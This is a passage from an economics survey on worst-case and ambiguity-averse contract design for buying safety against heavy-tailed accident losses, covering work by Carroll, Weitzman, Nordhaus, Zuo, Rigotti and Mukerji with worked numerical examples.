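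An upper limit on the average loss is therefore enough for this contract. It tolerates overestimates better than a reliable contract, under which a principal that overestimates the average loss pays the agent for luck.

For the hazards with the largest losses, even an upper limit on the average may be hard to defend. Statisticians describe a heavy tail by its tail index α, where the chance of a loss above z falls roughly as z^(−α). If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates of α. These are between 0.6 and 0.7 for both nuclear accident losses and cyber losses, and about 0.85 for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta. For banks' operational losses, the estimates were below 1 in six of eight business lines, though the difference was statistically significant in only two.

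With an index of 0.65, the average loss does not converge as the record gets longer. The total of n losses grows roughly like n^(1/0.65), so the observed average typically more than triples each time the record becomes ten times as long. Any finite record has a finite average, which will usually look reassuring until the next very large loss.

Actual losses are finite because only a finite amount can be destroyed. Chen and Wang defend infinite-mean models because they often fit the data better, and warn that capping them can give varying or misleading results. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, consider losses with a true maximum H so far above every observation that the data look just like data from a distribution with an infinite mean. Their method transforms the losses to remove the bound, fits a power-law tail to the transformed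 data, and converts back to obtain what they call the shadow mean, which is finite and depends on H.

For large H, the shadow mean in their formula grows in proportion to H^(1−α). With an index α of 0.65, two experts who disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the largest possible loss will disagree by a factor of about 11 about the average. That disagreement affects the threshold contract because the guarantee shrinks almost exponentially as b grows. If the plant's average loss could be 11 times $50 million while first-best precautions still avoid only $50 million, a contract designed for the higher average guarantees about $110 a year. So the contract depends on the largest possible loss when the principal has to estimate the average from a heavy-tailed record, even though it didn't when the average was given.

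### Weitzman's argument and the replies to it

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that this difficulty can arise even when the data show no heavy tail. His example is a society deciding how much present consumption to give up for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the far future. The society knows that the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but it has to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. It should therefore average over all the spreads that the observations leave plausible, which gives a Student-t distribution, whose tails follow a power law. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount of data makes them as thin as those of a normal distribution.

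In this model, the value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls, while the probability of such a fall shrinks only as a power of its size. For every finite n, the product of the two grows without bound, so the society should be willing to give up an unlimited amount for a guaranteed extra unit.

The same arithmetic applies to accident costs if their logarithm follows a bell curve, a common model for insurance claims. The average loss is finite when the curve's spread is known, but the predicted average is infinite when the spread is estimated as in Weitzman's example, even for a principal that cares only about money.

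Weitzman avoids an infinite answer by setting a floor under consumption, tied to the value society places on avoiding its own destruction. If that value is 100 times annual consumption per head, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. Under his "dismal theorem", the amount worth giving up grows without limit as this value rises. A bound makes the answer finite, but the answer then depends on that bound, which nobody knows how to choose. He allows one exception, for cases where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage, as with a single warehouse fire, but he does not think climate change qualifies.

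Nordhaus (2010) replies in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that utility falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10 to the power of a million. The tail must also be heavy enough relative to the degree of risk aversion. In a simplified version, Nordhaus finds that the relevant average is infinite only if the coefficient of risk aversion is at least one more than the tail exponent.

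He then looks for such a tail in ten-year falls in output per head across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated exponent is 4.2 for falls of more than about 15%, and 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls of more than 70%. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considers higher than people normally show. These data are good evidence about wars, revolutions and commodity slumps, but weaker evidence about Weitzman's subject, a kind of disaster that has not yet happened.

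*Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) surveys other replies that test how much the choice of bound matters. Costello and colleagues found that the share of consumption worth paying to eliminate climate damage stays between 3% and 5% whether possible warming is capped at 20°C or 50°C. That result relies on a mild damage function, in which 11°C of warming reduces output by a fifth. Newbold and Daigneault instead set a minimum level of consumption. If the minimum is 0.5% of the current level, society should pay 10% of consumption a year, and if it is a ten-millionth, society should pay 99%. The choice of bound therefore has little effect when damages level off well before reaching it, but otherwise it determines the result.

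Nordhaus's most useful point for contracts is that an expected loss can be infinite without affecting the best policy, if the policy enters the calculation separately from the uncertain quantity. Effort enters separately in Carroll and Meng's model, so first-best effort is the same whatever the tail of the distribution.

He also suggests testing whether the best policy keeps changing as the analysis includes rarer and rarer events. For example, as a planner considers rarer earthquakes, the safe distance between buildings and a fault might stop growing, or it might keep increasing from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000. Reliable contracts fail this test because each increase in the largest loss considered calls for weaker incentives. The threshold contract passes as long as the principal has a limit on the average.

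The principal could even manage without knowing the average. If it knows that at least 90% of years bring no raw loss, the contract in the example gains at least 90% of $7.4 million, or $6.6 million a year, no matter how heavy the tail is. This fits Chen and Wang's advice to use rank-based statistics when one can't rule out an infinite mean. But the result should be treated with suspicion, because all of that $6.6 million comes from effort in years when nothing goes wrong.

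### When the agent acts before the shock

The threshold contract works only because the agent sees the shock before acting. An agent that must act first, like the builder of a sea wall, has to weigh its pay across all the losses that might occur, and the principal does not know how likely those losses are.

Suppose the principal knows only that the average annual loss is $50 million without precautions and $25 million with them, and offers a bonus for any year with a loss below $10 million. These averages are consistent with a plant that, without precautions, loses nothing except in one year in a million, when it loses $50 trillion. Precautions halve the size of that rare loss. The agent then collects the bonus in 999,999 years out of a million with or without precautions, so no bonus, however large, would persuade it to pay for them.

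Changing the pay schedule does not help. Zuo's proof for this order of events uses the highest average pay that the agent could receive for each average outcome, over all distributions with that average. This maximum is a concave function of the average outcome, so it never gets steeper as outcomes improve. With unlimited losses, if the maximum rose anywhere, it would be below zero for bad enough average outcomes. Limited liability rules out negative pay, so the maximum cannot rise at all, and some distribution consistent with the averages leaves the agent with no reason to make an effort. Zuo assumes that outcomes have a lower limit and does not discuss this case, but the conclusion follows from the geometry of his proof.

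So the small guarantee in the previous tables covers only work done after the shock is known. Edmans and Gabaix's results also hold in continuous time, where shocks and actions are simultaneous, which partly justifies this timing. Continuous time roughly describes an operator that adjusts to conditions hour by hour, but not decisions about design, siting and staffing, which may determine most of the risk of a very large accident.

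### When precautions do not subtract a fixed amount

Additivity weakens the result more than timing does. In the model, an agent facing no raw loss who exerts first-best effort still "avoids" $50 million, so a year without an accident becomes a year with a $50 million gain. That is normal when effort raises a firm's output, but a safety crew can't prevent damage that was never going to happen.

Suppose precautions can avoid no more than the raw loss, which is zero in 97.5% of years and $2 billion in the other 2.5%, so the average is still $50 million. In a year with no raw loss, the threshold contract pays the agent $11.4 million for doing nothing. In a $2 billion year, the agent receives nothing and makes no effort. The principal loses about $11 million a year on average, whereas the additive model predicted a gain of at least $3.2 million.

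No contract can guarantee that after-the-fact effort will benefit a principal who knows only the average loss and the smallest loss. Suppose raw losses occur in only a fraction p of years and each equals m/p, so that the average loss is m. After-the-fact effort can save at most a fixed amount in each of those years, so the average saving goes to zero as p shrinks, even if the principal can observe effort perfectly.

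Knowing the largest possible loss restores some guarantee, because losses of at most $2 billion can average $50 million a year only if they occur in at least 2.5% of years. Even then, the guarantee can't exceed 2.5% of the $25 million first-best surplus, or about $0.6 million a year. The guarantee again requires a bound on the worst shock, this time because the bound limits how rare the losses can be.

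Many precautions save more when the loss is larger. Climate policy researchers similarly distinguish cutting emissions, which flattens the tail by reducing damage most in the worst cases, from transferring a fixed amount of consumption to the future. As Conte and Kelly explain, Karp showed that a society able to make such a transfer would never give up more than half of what it has, which removes the dismal theorem's most extreme implication. In Millner's model of emissions cuts, the total worth paying is finite if the policy is effective enough and infinite if it is not.

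The simplest example for a hazard is a precaution that divides every loss by the same factor. Its average saving is a fixed share of the average loss, so concentrating the losses in a few years no longer makes it worthless. Suppose that h halvings of the loss cost 5h² million dollars, whatever the size of the loss, so one halving costs $5 million and two cost $20 million. The argument for reliable contracts still works with the logarithm of the loss in place of the loss. To get one halving after every shock, the principal should raise pay by $10 million each time the realised loss halves.

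The agent's rent then rises by $10 million each time the largest possible loss doubles. Raising the maximum from $2 billion to $2 trillion takes about ten doublings, so it adds about $100 million. Under the additive contract that charged the agent one cent per dollar of loss, the same change would raise the rent from $19.5 million to about $20 billion. An error in the maximum therefore costs far less when precautions work proportionally, although the rent still has no limit if the loss has none. Even with a maximum of $2 billion, an agent facing a raw loss of $50 million would collect about $58 million, more than twice the $25 million it saves.

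When precautions change only how often accidents happen, the payment rule does not depend on the unknown maximum loss. The bonus is c/(p₀ − p₁), where p₀ − p₁ is the amount by which precautions reduce the chance of an accident. Models of accident rates build on this separation between the bonus and the size of the loss. Heavier tails then make the precautions more valuable without raising the bonus. To guarantee a benefit, the principal needs a lower limit on the average damage per accident instead of an upper one. It also needs a lower limit on p₀ − p₁, and there may be no data from which to set one for an accident that has never happened.

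## Worst-case contracts when actions are unknown or only averages are known

The models so far assumed that the principal knew what each level of precaution costs and how much it saves, but few regulators know this. A plant operator may be able to meet a safety target in ways the regulator doesn't know about, and some of these may be worse for the public than open neglect. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, looks for the best payment rule for a principal that knows only some of the agent's possible actions and wants protection against the others.

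An action in this model has a cost c to the agent and a probability distribution over output y. The principal knows at least one action whose average output exceeds its cost. The agent may also have any number of other actions, each with any non-negative cost, and the principal assigns no probabilities to them. Output has a known lowest value, which Carroll sets to zero. As in Carroll and Meng's model, limited liability applies and both parties care only about average amounts of money. Carroll proves that no contract has a higher guarantee than the best linear contract, which pays the agent a share α of output.

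### How a share of output produces a guarantee

Under a share α, the principal keeps (1 − α)/α dollars for every dollar it pays out. The agent can always take the known action and earn αE[y] − c, so it will choose an unknown action only if it earns at least as much that way. Its average pay is therefore never below αE[y] − c, and the principal's guarantee is

((1 − α)/α) · (αE[y] − c) = (1 − α)(E[y] − c/α).

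Suppose the known action produces 100 on average and costs the agent 4. With a share of 0.2, the agent can count on 20 − 4 = 16, so it won't choose any action that pays it less than 16 on average. The principal receives four times what it pays the agent, so it gets at least 64. The worst case is an unknown action that costs nothing and produces 80 on average. The agent is willing to switch to it because it loses 4 in pay but saves 4 in cost. If no such action exists, the agent takes the known one and the principal gets 80.

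A smaller share leaves the principal more of each dollar but makes the agent more willing to take worse actions. At a share of 0.1, the agent would accept a costless action that produces only 60, and the guarantee falls to 54. At 0.5, the principal gives away so much that the guarantee is only 46. The best share is √(c/E[y]), which is 0.2 here, and it guarantees (√E[y] − √c)², or (10 − 2)² = 64.

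If the principal knows several actions, it should base the contract on the one with the largest √E[y] − √c, which need not be the one with the largest surplus. An action that produces 130 at a cost of 25 has a surplus of 105, compared with 96 for the first action, but it guarantees the principal only about 41. The agent needs a large share of the output to choose an expensive action, and has more room to substitute a cheaper one.

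The share limits how much the principal can lose from the agent's unknown actions, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For example, a costless action that produces 81 is better for the agent than the known one, but it cuts the principal's payoff from 80 to about 65. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey, therefore overstates the theorem when it summarizes it as meaning that any unknown action that benefits the agent also benefits the principal.

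### Why other contracts guarantee no more

A target bonus can go wrong when the agent has an action the principal doesn't know about. Suppose the known action always produces at least 50, and the principal pays a flat 20 whenever output reaches 50. The agent can count on 16, as before. But a costless unknown action that produces 50 four times in five, and nothing otherwise, also earns the agent 16 on average, and it leaves the principal with an average of 0.8 × (50 − 20) = 24.

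In his proof, Carroll finds the equivalent weak point in any contract. On a plot of pay against output, each action's average output and average pay give a point in the region made up of the pay curve and all straight lines between its points. The principal's worst case is the point where average pay just matches what the known actions guarantee the agent and average output is as low as possible. This point is on the region's left edge, so a straight line can pass through it with the whole pay curve on or below the line.

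The principal can use that line as the new contract. It pays at least as much as the old contract at every output, so the agent is still guaranteed at least as much as before. Along the line, the principal's payoff rises with the agent's pay, so the principal's guarantee is no lower either. If the line pays a positive amount at zero output, the principal can remove that constant without changing the agent's choice.

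Carroll shows that the result still holds if the principal fears just one extra action, as long as that action could be anything. It can fail if the principal fears only small variations on the actions it already knows.

The theorem also holds if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output, which rules out producing large outputs for free. If that minimum cost also depends on the averages of other things the principal observes, the best contract may pay for those too, each at a fixed rate.

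Carroll's model assumes that costs cannot be negative, which is a more serious restriction for safety because cutting corners often saves an operator money. If an unknown action could save the agent up to g, Carroll's formulas hold with c + g in place of c. In the example, a possible saving of 32 raises the best share to 0.6 and lowers the guarantee from 64 to 16. Once the possible saving reaches 96, which is the whole surplus from the known action, no contract guarantees anything.

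*Robust Contracts with Exploration* (Liu 2022) studies a principal that hires a series of agents and can learn about unknown actions by seeing afterwards which action each agent took. Linear contracts are still optimal, but the best share changes. With two periods and one known action, the principal should offer the first agent more than the one-period share if new actions can appear later, because a larger share makes it harder for valuable actions to go undiscovered. If every agent has the same fixed set of actions, it should offer less. Seeing the action afterwards is a strong assumption for safety, roughly equivalent to a full and accurate audit at the end of each contract.

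### Why the theorem does not carry over to losses

Setting the lowest output to zero is harmless only if a lowest output exists. Carroll notes that without this normalisation, the contract pays α times the difference between output and its lowest possible value. For a buyer of safety, that is α(M − s) after a loss of s, where M is the largest possible loss, so the principal must know M to write the contract.

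Even with a known M, the contract is expensive when M is far above the average loss. Suppose a careless plant loses $50 million in an average year, and precautions costing $5 million would reduce this to $10 million. If M is $100 million, the average output of a careful plant, measured as M − s, is $90 million. The best share is about 24%, and the principal's losses and payments together average at most $47.4 million. If the principal paid nothing, its losses would average $50 million, because Carroll assumes that an indifferent agent picks the known costless action rather than a worse one. The contract therefore guarantees the principal a gain of only $2.6 million, although the precautions create a surplus of $35 million.

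In general, if precautions cost c, avoid d on average and leave an average loss of ℓ, paying for them raises the guarantee only when

M − ℓ < (d + c)²/(4c).

For this plant, M must be below about $111 million. If the largest possible loss is $2 billion, the principal gets the best guarantee by paying nothing.

If losses have no upper bound, making the agent bear any fixed share of them breaches limited liability, because a large enough loss makes the payment negative. The principal could stop the payment at zero, for example by paying 25% of the amount by which the loss falls short of $100 million. Suppose a careful plant always loses $10 million, so the agent receives $22.5 million and keeps $17.5 million after spending $5 million on precautions. The agent may also have a practice, unknown to the principal, that costs nothing and causes no loss in 70% of years. It would earn the agent the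 same $17.5 million on average, even with no payment in the other 30% of years. The loss in those years could be any size, so the principal's average loss has no limit.

The same problem affects every contract that persuades an agent to pay for care. A careful agent nets less than the highest payment in the contract because it pays for care. The agent could therefore net the same amount from a practice that costs nothing but leaves some chance of disaster, and when losses are unlimited, even a tiny chance removes the guarantee. The threshold contract of the previous section avoids this problem only because the agent in that model can't make the shocks worse.

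### When the principal knows the worst available distribution

In *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, Antić (2021) lets the principal, an investor funding an entrepreneur, rule out the most harmful actions. The investor knows a baseline technology that the entrepreneur certainly has, and a lower-bound distribution of profit. For any profit level, no available action is more likely to fall short of it than the lower-bound distribution is. Antić looks for the contract that is best for the entrepreneur among those that guarantee the investor a required return.

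In his example, profit is 0, 0.5 or 1, effort makes the higher profits more likely, and first-best effort is 1. The investor requires a return of 1/48.

| What the investor knows | What the investor receives | Effort | Entrepreneur's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact technology | About 0.03 if profit is 0.5, nothing if it is 1 | 0.93 | 0.145 |
| The baseline, and that profit is zero at most 5/6 of the time | The first 0.125 of any profit | 0.6 | 0.075 |
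| The baseline only | 25% of profit | 0.5 | 0.0625 |

The contract in the top row motivates the entrepreneur best, but if the entrepreneur had an unknown technology that made a profit of 1 more likely, the investor would receive nothing more often. The middle contract is debt, under which the investor takes profit up to a fixed amount and the entrepreneur keeps the rest. The bottom contract is equity, under which the investor takes a fixed share of profit.

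Antić proves that equity is efficient when the lower bound rules nothing out, which agrees with Carroll. Debt is efficient when the lower bound is as good as the baseline and higher profits are always stronger evidence of effort. Between these extremes, a mix of debt and equity can be efficient, but Antić shows this only for particular sets of technologies and low enough required returns. He expects equity in new industries, where investors have little experience, and debt in established ones such as restaurants.

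In a debt contract applied to losses, the buyer of safety pays T − s if the loss s is below a threshold T, and nothing otherwise. The payment doesn't depend on the largest possible loss. Antić assumes that profit is bounded, but a lower-bound distribution with a finite average would limit the damage even if individual losses were unbounded, because no available action could have a higher average loss.

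This is of limited help to a buyer of safety. When the lower bound equals the baseline, the buyer gets its highest guarantee by paying nothing. Debt is then the best way to strengthen the agent's incentives for a given reduction in that guarantee, but the buyer needs some other reason to accept the reduction. The buyer must also know how heavy the tail could be under practices it has never seen, and most regulators don't know this even for practices they have seen.

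### When the principal knows only averages

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, instead assume that the principal knows every action the agent can take, along with its cost and average output, but nothing else about the output distributions. A linear contract again gives the principal the highest guaranteed payoff.

Average pay under a linear contract depends only on average output, so the principal knows exactly what it will earn on average. Any other contract can be compared with the linear contract that makes the same payments at the lowest and highest possible outputs. If every action leads only to those two outputs, the principal earns the same average amount under both contracts. Under the linear contract, it earns that amount for all distributions with the same average outputs, so the other contract's worst case is no better. Zuo gives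 this short proof, which requires both a lowest and a highest output.

In the earlier example, an action produces 100 at a cost of 4. If the principal is sure that the agent's only alternative is to do nothing and produce nothing, a share of 4% is enough to motivate the agent, and the principal keeps 96. If the principal also fears unknown actions, the most it can guarantee itself is the 64 found above, a loss of a third of the surplus.

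Knowing the full list also helps the buyer of safety, but not enough for rare disasters. At the plant, precautions avoid $40 million of losses for $5 million, so the agent needs 12.5% of M − s. If M is $100 million, the pay averages $11.25 million and the principal gains $28.75 million compared with paying nothing. The gain disappears when M reaches $330 million, up from $111 million in Carroll's model. With M at $2 billion, the principal would pay about $249 million a year to avoid $40 million of losses. If losses are unlimited, no contract works, as the previous section showed for an agent that acts before the shock.

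Linear contracts can be a poor choice for a principal that does know the distributions. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen prove that when the agent has n actions, the best contract can earn the principal up to n times as much as the best linear one. The gap grows only with the logarithm of the ratio between the actions' highest and lowest average outputs, so it is large only when the actions differ enormously in average output.

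Zuo extends the result to an agent with several tasks, each with its own signal. The principal knows the average signals for each combination of efforts, and its best contract pays a fixed rate per unit of each signal. With several signals there is no single pair of extreme outcomes, so the proof starts instead from the highest average pay that any distribution allows, as in the previous section. It then finds the combination of efforts that maximizes this pay minus the agent's cost. At that combination, one linear schedule (plus a constant) both motivates the agent and matches what the original contract would pay in an unfavourable case.

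Zuo also calculates the share of the first-best surplus that the principal can secure, which is about 79% when the principal's benefit grows with the square root of effort and the agent's cost grows with the square of effort. The calculation assumes that an agent making no effort produces signals that average zero. If a careless plant would still score well, the principal would pay for that score too.

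This model is useful when losses are unlimited because the signals the principal pays for are separate from its benefit from effort. Zuo's proof uses a bounded range of signals, but the losses need no bound. A regulator could pay for inspection scores between 0 and 100, however large an accident might be, as long as it knew how effort affects the average score and what that effort is worth.

This approach is weak because the agent may be able to raise its score without making the plant safer. Zuo rules this out by assuming that the principal knows the average effect of every action. If the principal doesn't know these effects, it faces Carroll's problem again, and it lacks the protection that comes from sharing the actual outcome with the agent. Paying for signals therefore removes the need for a bound on losses, but the principal must be confident that the signals track safety.

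### Randomising over contracts

A principal worried about unknown actions can sometimes do better by choosing its contract at random. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, shows that randomizing between two linear contracts gives a strictly higher guarantee than the best single contract whenever that single contract pays a positive share.

In the example with output of 100 and a cost of 4, suppose the principal tosses a coin to choose between shares of 20% and 15%. On its own, the 15% contract could lead the agent to a costless action that produces only 73. But if the agent also has the costless action that produces 80, which is the worst case for the 20% contract, the agent prefers that action under both contracts. The principal then gets 80% of 80 half the time and 85% of 80 the other half, an average of 66, compared with 64 under the 20%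 contract alone. No other set of hidden actions gives the principal a lower average.

Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, find that a principal who picks the contract at random should still make every possible contract linear, and that the gain over using a single contract can be arbitrarily large. Offering the agent a menu of contracts adds nothing. The gain depends on the agent's options being fixed before the principal draws the contract. That is plausible if the uncertainty concerns existing equipment and techniques, but less so if the operator can look for loopholes after seeing its contract. Random contracts also rely on a known lowest output, so they do not solve the problem of unlimited losses.

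### The worst-case models compared

In the table, the range of losses means the smallest and largest possible loss.

| Model | What is unknown | What the principal must know | Best contract | Are unlimited losses allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and Meng, worst shock known | Shape of the shock distribution | Cost of effort, average loss, largest loss | Linear in the loss, flattened where pay would be lowest | No |
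| Threshold contract, derived from Carroll and Meng | Shape of the shock distribution and the largest loss | Cost of effort, smallest loss, an upper limit on the average loss | Incentives that weaken as losses grow, then stop | Yes, if the agent acts after the shock and precautions save a fixed amount |
| Carroll | Some of the agent's actions | One worthwhile action, range of losses | Fixed share of the gap between the largest and the actual loss | No |
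| Kambhampati and colleagues | Some of the agent's actions | As in Carroll's model, and that the agent's options are fixed before the draw | Fixed share, drawn at random | No |
| Antić | Some of the agent's actions | A baseline, the worst available distribution, range of losses | Debt, equity or a mixture, chosen for efficiency at a given guarantee | Not in the model, though a worst distribution with a finite average would limit the average loss |
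| Dütting and colleagues | Distribution of outcomes for each action | Cost and average outcome of every action, range of losses | Fixed share of the gap between the largest and the actual loss | No |
| Zuo | Distribution of signals for each effort level | Cost and value of effort, average signals, range of signals | Fixed rate for each signal | Yes, if the signals are bounded and the value of effort is known |

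## Contracts when the principal or the agent is averse to ambiguity

In the models so far, the principal designs the contract for the worst case because it wants a guarantee, while the agent usually knows its own situation and maximises its average payoff. In models of ambiguity aversion, pessimism is part of a party's preferences, and the agent can be pessimistic as well as the principal. The set of probabilities that a pessimistic party considers may also be narrow. An operator might think that a carefully run plant has an accident risk between 0.5% and 1.5% a year, whereas Carroll and Meng's principal allows for every distribution with the specified average and worst shock.

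The classic evidence for ambiguity aversion is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, which later laboratory studies confirmed. *Ambiguity Aversion and Cost-Plus Procurement Contracts* (Mukerji, 2003) describes it using two urns. The first holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the second holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer a $100 bet on the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains this, because anyone who thinks red is less likely than black there should prefer the second urn when betting on black.

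### Ways to model ambiguity aversion

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, a party has a set P of probability distributions in mind and values an option f by its lowest expected utility over that set:

V(f) = min over p in P of E_p[u(f)].

Mukerji uses a more general version that puts weight α on the lowest expected utility and 1 − α on the highest. A larger α means more aversion to ambiguity.

The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji adds weights μ for how likely the party thinks each distribution is. The party works out its expected utility under each distribution, applies an increasing concave function φ to the result, and takes the average:

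V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_p[u(f)])].

If φ is a straight line, ambiguity doesn't affect the party's judgment. The more concave φ is, the closer the party comes to judging by the worst case.

Bewley's model drops the assumption that a party can always rank two options. A party prefers one option to another only if every distribution in P gives the first a higher expected utility. Bewley also assumes inertia, so a party that cannot rank its options stays with the status quo. Rigotti (2001), in *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model*, cites a study in which almost half of a sample of savers left their portfolios unchanged for nine years. This is consistent with inertia, but the savers may instead have been inattentive.

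### How ambiguity changes the price of safety

Suppose precautions cost $10 million a year and leave an accident risk between 0.5% and 1.5%, while neglect leaves a risk between 1% and 3%. An agent that used the midpoints, 1% and 2%, would need the $1 billion bonus from the plant example. An agent that judges by the worst case compares a risk of 1.5% with 3%, so it thinks precautions improve its chance of collecting the bonus by 1.5 percentage points. A bonus of $10 million/0.015, or about $667 million, is enough for this agent.

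Now suppose long experience has shown that the risk under neglect is exactly 2%, while the effect of precautions is as uncertain as before. The worst-case agent compares 1.5% with 2%, so it needs $10 million / 0.005, or $2 billion.

Dumav and Khan's *Moral Hazard with Non-Additive Uncertainty* (2018) gives the general formula for the bonus, which is the extra cost of the precautions divided by the difference between the agent's worst-case chances of earning it with and without them. Ambiguity aversion therefore makes safety cheaper when the agent finds neglect the more uncertain option, as with routine maintenance of a poorly understood plant. It makes safety more expensive when the precautions are the unfamiliar part, as with a new safety device at a plant with a long record.

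If the new device left a risk between 0.5% and 2.5%, no bonus would persuade the worst-case agent to install it, because the agent fears that the device would make accidents more likely. Dumav and Khan prove more generally that the principal cannot induce a costly action if the agent thinks it could produce every distribution that some cheaper action could.

The other versions of the model give different prices. One smooth agent has φ(x) = −e^(−x/10), where x is in millions of dollars, and regards the two ends of each range as equally likely. It needs about $791 million when neglect is uncertain and $1.16 billion when neglect means exactly 2%. An agent that looks only at the best case needs $2 billion when neglect is uncertain and $667 million when it isn't, the reverse of the worst-case figures.

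The principal's aversion to ambiguity can also raise or lower the size of accident loss at which the principal becomes willing to pay the bonus.

| | Neglect means 1% to 3% | Neglect means exactly 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus that a worst-case agent needs | $667 million | $2 billion |
| Accident cost above which a principal using midpoints pays it | $66 billion | $198 billion |
| Accident cost above which a worst-case principal pays it | $44 billion | $394 billion |

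When neither side is averse to ambiguity, the principal pays only if an accident would cost more than $99 billion. A more pessimistic regulator does not always buy more safety, because when the uncertainty is about the precautions, such a regulator doubts them as much as the operator does.

Better evidence about the precautions would reduce the cost of incentives. If trials showed that the new device leaves a risk of at most 1%, the worst-case agent's bonus would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion. Dicks and Fulghieri (2024), in *Uncertainty, Contracting, and Beliefs in Organizations*, study a firm with several divisions, where uncertainty leads headquarters and the division managers to disagree and the disagreement worsens moral hazard. They find that headquarters can also reduce the cost of incentives with contracts that hedge the managers' uncertainty, which helps to explain why firms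 pay managers in equity.

### Why a single bonus can be the best contract

Bewley's agent is harder to motivate because a bonus must make precautions the better choice under every belief the agent holds. Suppose the agent believes the risk is 1% to 3% with neglect and 0.5% to 1.5% with precautions. No bonus can work here, because the ranges overlap. The agent cannot rule out that the risk is 1.2% either way, in which case precautions would burden the agent without reducing the risk. Rigotti proves that without inertia, any such overlap prevents the principal from inducing the costlier action.

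Inertia helps if the agent's status quo is refusing the contract. The contract must then make care better than refusal under every belief, but it need only make neglect no better than refusal under one belief. In the example, Rigotti's formula gives a contract that pays the agent $20 million after an accident-free year and charges it about $647 million after an accident. The agent breaks even at the highest accident risk it considers possible, which is 1.5% with care and 3% without. A principal that puts the risk at 1% expects to pay $13.3 million, which is $3.3 million more than the precautions cost.

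But Rigotti's agent has unlimited wealth. If the agent cannot pay the $647 million and the principal must offer a bonus instead, accepting the contract and being careless is better for the agent than refusing it under every belief, because the agent pays nothing and may collect the bonus. The overlap then rules out any contract, with or without inertia. Inertia could also work against safety if a plant already runs carelessly and its operator regards those habits as the status quo.

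Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2011), in *Knightian uncertainty and moral hazard*, build on this model and give conditions under which the unique best contract is a flat payment plus a bonus. The contract sorts outcomes into two groups and pays the bonus for every outcome in one of them. The result holds for an agent who is risk-neutral or slightly risk-averse.

Rigotti's earlier version shows why the contract is simple. The principal assigns a single distribution to each action, and the agent's set contains that distribution along with others on every side of it. If the contract has three levels of pay, then for any gap between two levels, the agent's set includes a distribution that makes the higher level less likely than the principal thinks. Variation in pay is therefore worth less to the agent than it costs the principal, so the principal removes as much as it can, keeping only the two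 levels needed to make care pay better than neglect. Rigotti also assumes a finite number of outcomes and a technical condition on the shape of the agent's belief sets. With more than two actions, the contract may need as many levels of pay as there are actions, unless further conditions hold.

A contract whose pay depends only on whether the loss exceeds a threshold suits a buyer of safety that cannot name a largest loss. But once a loss has passed the threshold, the agent has no reason to contain it. Dumav and Khan add limited liability and find that a bonus for reaching a threshold level of output can induce costly effort under worst-case, weighted and Bewley preferences. They assume that costlier actions improve the agent's worst-case chance of reaching each level of output, with diminishing returns. They do not show that the bonus is the cheapest contract.

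Ambiguity also undermines a familiar solution to moral hazard. As Carroll and Meng point out, a principal could pay an agent without limited liability a fixed fee to bear all losses. But Rigotti proves that an agent with inertia and imprecise beliefs will not accept any fee the principal is willing to pay. Suppose an accident costs $2 billion and neglect carries a 1% to 3% chance of one. To bear every loss, the agent asks for $40 million a year, which is 1.5% of $2 billion plus the $10 million for precautions. Under the contract with the $647 million charge, the principal's payments and uncovered losses average $33.3 million. The difference grows with the size of the accident. At $200 billion, the agent would ask for about $3.01 billion, while the incentive contract would cost the principal about $2.01 billion.

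### Ambiguity and cost-plus procurement

Mukerji applies ambiguity aversion to contracts that split a cost between the two sides. A government pays a contractor δ + γC for an item, where C is the item's final cost. If γ is 0, the contract has a fixed price and the contractor keeps every dollar it saves. If γ is 1, the contract is cost-plus. The government covers all costs and adds a fixed fee, so the contractor has no financial reason to save.

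The cost is either high or low, less the contractor's effort e, which costs the contractor e²/2. The contractor keeps a share 1 − γ of any saving, so it chooses e = 1 − γ. Neither side knows the exact probability of a high cost, only that it lies in an interval of width A. Both use the weighted model, and the contractor puts more weight on the worst case (α_a) than the government does (α_p). The contractor's estimate of the cost is therefore higher than the government's by

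K = A(α_a − α_p)(C_H − C_L).

The government has to add e·K to the price to get the contractor to bear a share e of the cost. It chooses e to maximise e − e²/2 − eK, which gives e = 1 − K and γ = K. Once K reaches 1, the best contract is purely cost-plus. If both sides are equally averse to ambiguity, K is zero and a fixed price is best, no matter how ambiguous the cost is.

With quadratic costs, Carroll and Meng's principal solves the same problem with |a|, the distance from the average shock to the worst one, in place of K. The reasons differ, since their agent earns a rent because of limited liability, while Mukerji's contractor demands a premium for bearing ambiguity. If first-best effort again saves $10 million, incentives in Carroll and Meng's model disappear when the worst shock is $10 million below average. In Mukerji's model, if A is half a percentage point and the two sides' weights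 differ by 0.5, incentives disappear only when the range of costs reaches $4 billion. When ambiguity is narrow, incentives can therefore stay strong even if the worst outcome is very bad. But K still rises in proportion to the highest possible cost, so with a fixed A and no upper bound on the cost, the principal would cover all of it.

Mukerji offers this as an explanation of military contracting. He cites Scherer's finding that in 1960, cost-reimbursement contracts made up about 93% of the US Navy's research and development contracts by value in the major hard goods category, but only 17% of its production contracts. A US Air Force guide recommended cost-plus contracts when cost estimates ranged by more than 15% either way, and fixed prices when they ranged by no more than 3%.

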